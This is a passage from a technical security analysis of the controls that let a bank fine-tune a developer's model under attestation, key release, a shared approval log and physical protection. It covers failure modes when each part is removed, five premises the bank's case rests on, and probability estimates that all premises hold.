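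Stealing an approver's key would be less damaging but perhaps easier. The bank already has one of the three signatures, so it needs only one stolen key to reach two. If the victim read the log, they would find an approval they never gave. The contract could reduce this risk by requiring both the developer and the regulator to sign the approval for use.

### Taking away one part at a time

The next table shows the system with one part removed and the others left in place as far as they can still work. Its columns are the four claims the bank has to prove.

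| Part removed | Recorded steps happened | Steps were permitted | No other step was possible | Latest version is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Key release | Holds | Holds for recorded steps | Fails | Holds only for attested answers |
| Log | Holds | Fails for reused permissions | Holds | Fails |
| Physical protection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

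Without attestation, the key service cannot distinguish the approved training program from any other, so key release fails as a control too. The log still proves that two parties gave permission 9047, but the developer has only the bank's word that the training matched that permission.

Removing key release damages the history less, because the quotes for the bank's recorded training remain good evidence. But the bank keeps readable weights on its disk and can train another copy on the same server overnight, outside the protected environment, a gap that only governed chips could close.

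Without the log, only approved programs can read the weights, but the developer can no longer tell which version is current. The server's counter still blocks a rollback on that server, but not a fork on another. The bank could also use permission 9047 repeatedly, because each machine would treat it as new.

Removing physical protection makes the same four claims fail as removing attestation, but the failure is much harder to notice. Without attestation, the developer receives no quotes and knows something is wrong, whereas if the bank has opened the server and copied its key, valid-looking quotes keep arriving. A quote remains good evidence only if the parties logged its hash while the seal was known to be intact.

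### The argument in premises

The bank's case rests on five premises, each with its own assumptions.

1. **A valid quote shows which program ran and which files it read and wrote.** This assumes that nobody has extracted the server's key, that Intel and NVIDIA certify only genuine hardware, and that no attacker took over the program after it started. It also assumes that the GPU remains the one the virtual machine checked. The formal analysis of PAL\*M by Chantasantitam and colleagues treats the two as a single unit and does not model a later swap.

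2. **Approved programs make only permitted changes and never write out readable weights.** This assumes that reviewers found every serious bug in the source code and that the measured image came from that source.

3. **No readable copy of the model exists outside those programs.** This assumes that nobody kept one from before the controls began, that the company running the key service releases keys only under the policy, and that protected memory stays unreadable.

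4. **Every approved change satisfies the contract.** This assumes that the approvers protect their keys and judge carefully, and that the screening and evaluation catch whatever the contract forbids.

5. **The parties see the same log, and every serving machine follows it.** This assumes that they compare their copies and that the machines receive fresh entries.

If quotes are reliable and the approved programs behave as intended, the recorded steps happened. If the approvals also satisfy the contract, those steps were permitted. No other step was possible if only approved programs can read the weights and those programs make only permitted changes. Reliable quotes and a shared log show that the latest version is in use.

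The developer can estimate the probability that all five premises of the argument are true. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, that probability is about 77%. They are not fully independent, because a stolen server key would make the quotes unreliable and could also give the bank a readable copy. If the two premises affected by a stolen key always failed together, the probability would be about 81%.

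One weak premise can matter more than all the others. Suppose the developer trained version 1 on ordinary machines and thinks there is a 50% chance that no readable copy survives. If the other four premises each have a 95% chance of being true, and all five are again treated as independent, the whole argument has about a 41% chance of holding. Raising those four to 99% with better chips, audits and approvals would increase that only to 48%.
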